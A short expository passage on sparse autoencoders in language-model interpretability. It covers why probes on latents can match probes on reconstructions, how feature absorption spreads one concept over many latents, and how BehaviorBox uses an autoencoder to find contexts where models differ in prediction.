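A probe on the latents should not be at a great disadvantage in principle. A linear probe w applied to a reconstruction x̂ = Dc gives

w · x̂ = Σⱼ (w · Dⱼ)cⱼ

which is a weighted sum of the latents' activations. A probe with access to all the latents can therefore do anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction can. If it does worse than a probe on the original activations, the autoencoder may have discarded useful information, or there may be too few labelled examples to set tens of thousands of weights. A probe limited to a few latents has the further problem that one concept may be spread over many of them, as happens with feature absorption.

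Poor probing results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect a known concept. They are weaker evidence against using the autoencoders for exploration, where nobody has labelled examples because nobody yet knows what to look for. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an autoencoder for exploration, to find specific types of text on which language models differ in performance. The input for each word combines a vector representing the word in context with the probabilities the language models assigned to that word. A latent can then pick out a group of similar contexts in which one model predicts better than another.

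The autoencoder is close to the 2022 design, but it is used here to propose differences between models. Researchers can check a proposed difference by comparing the models' predictions on more text of the same type. They don't have to show that the latent corresponds to a unit inside either model, so the method can work even if the dictionary is neither unique nor complete.
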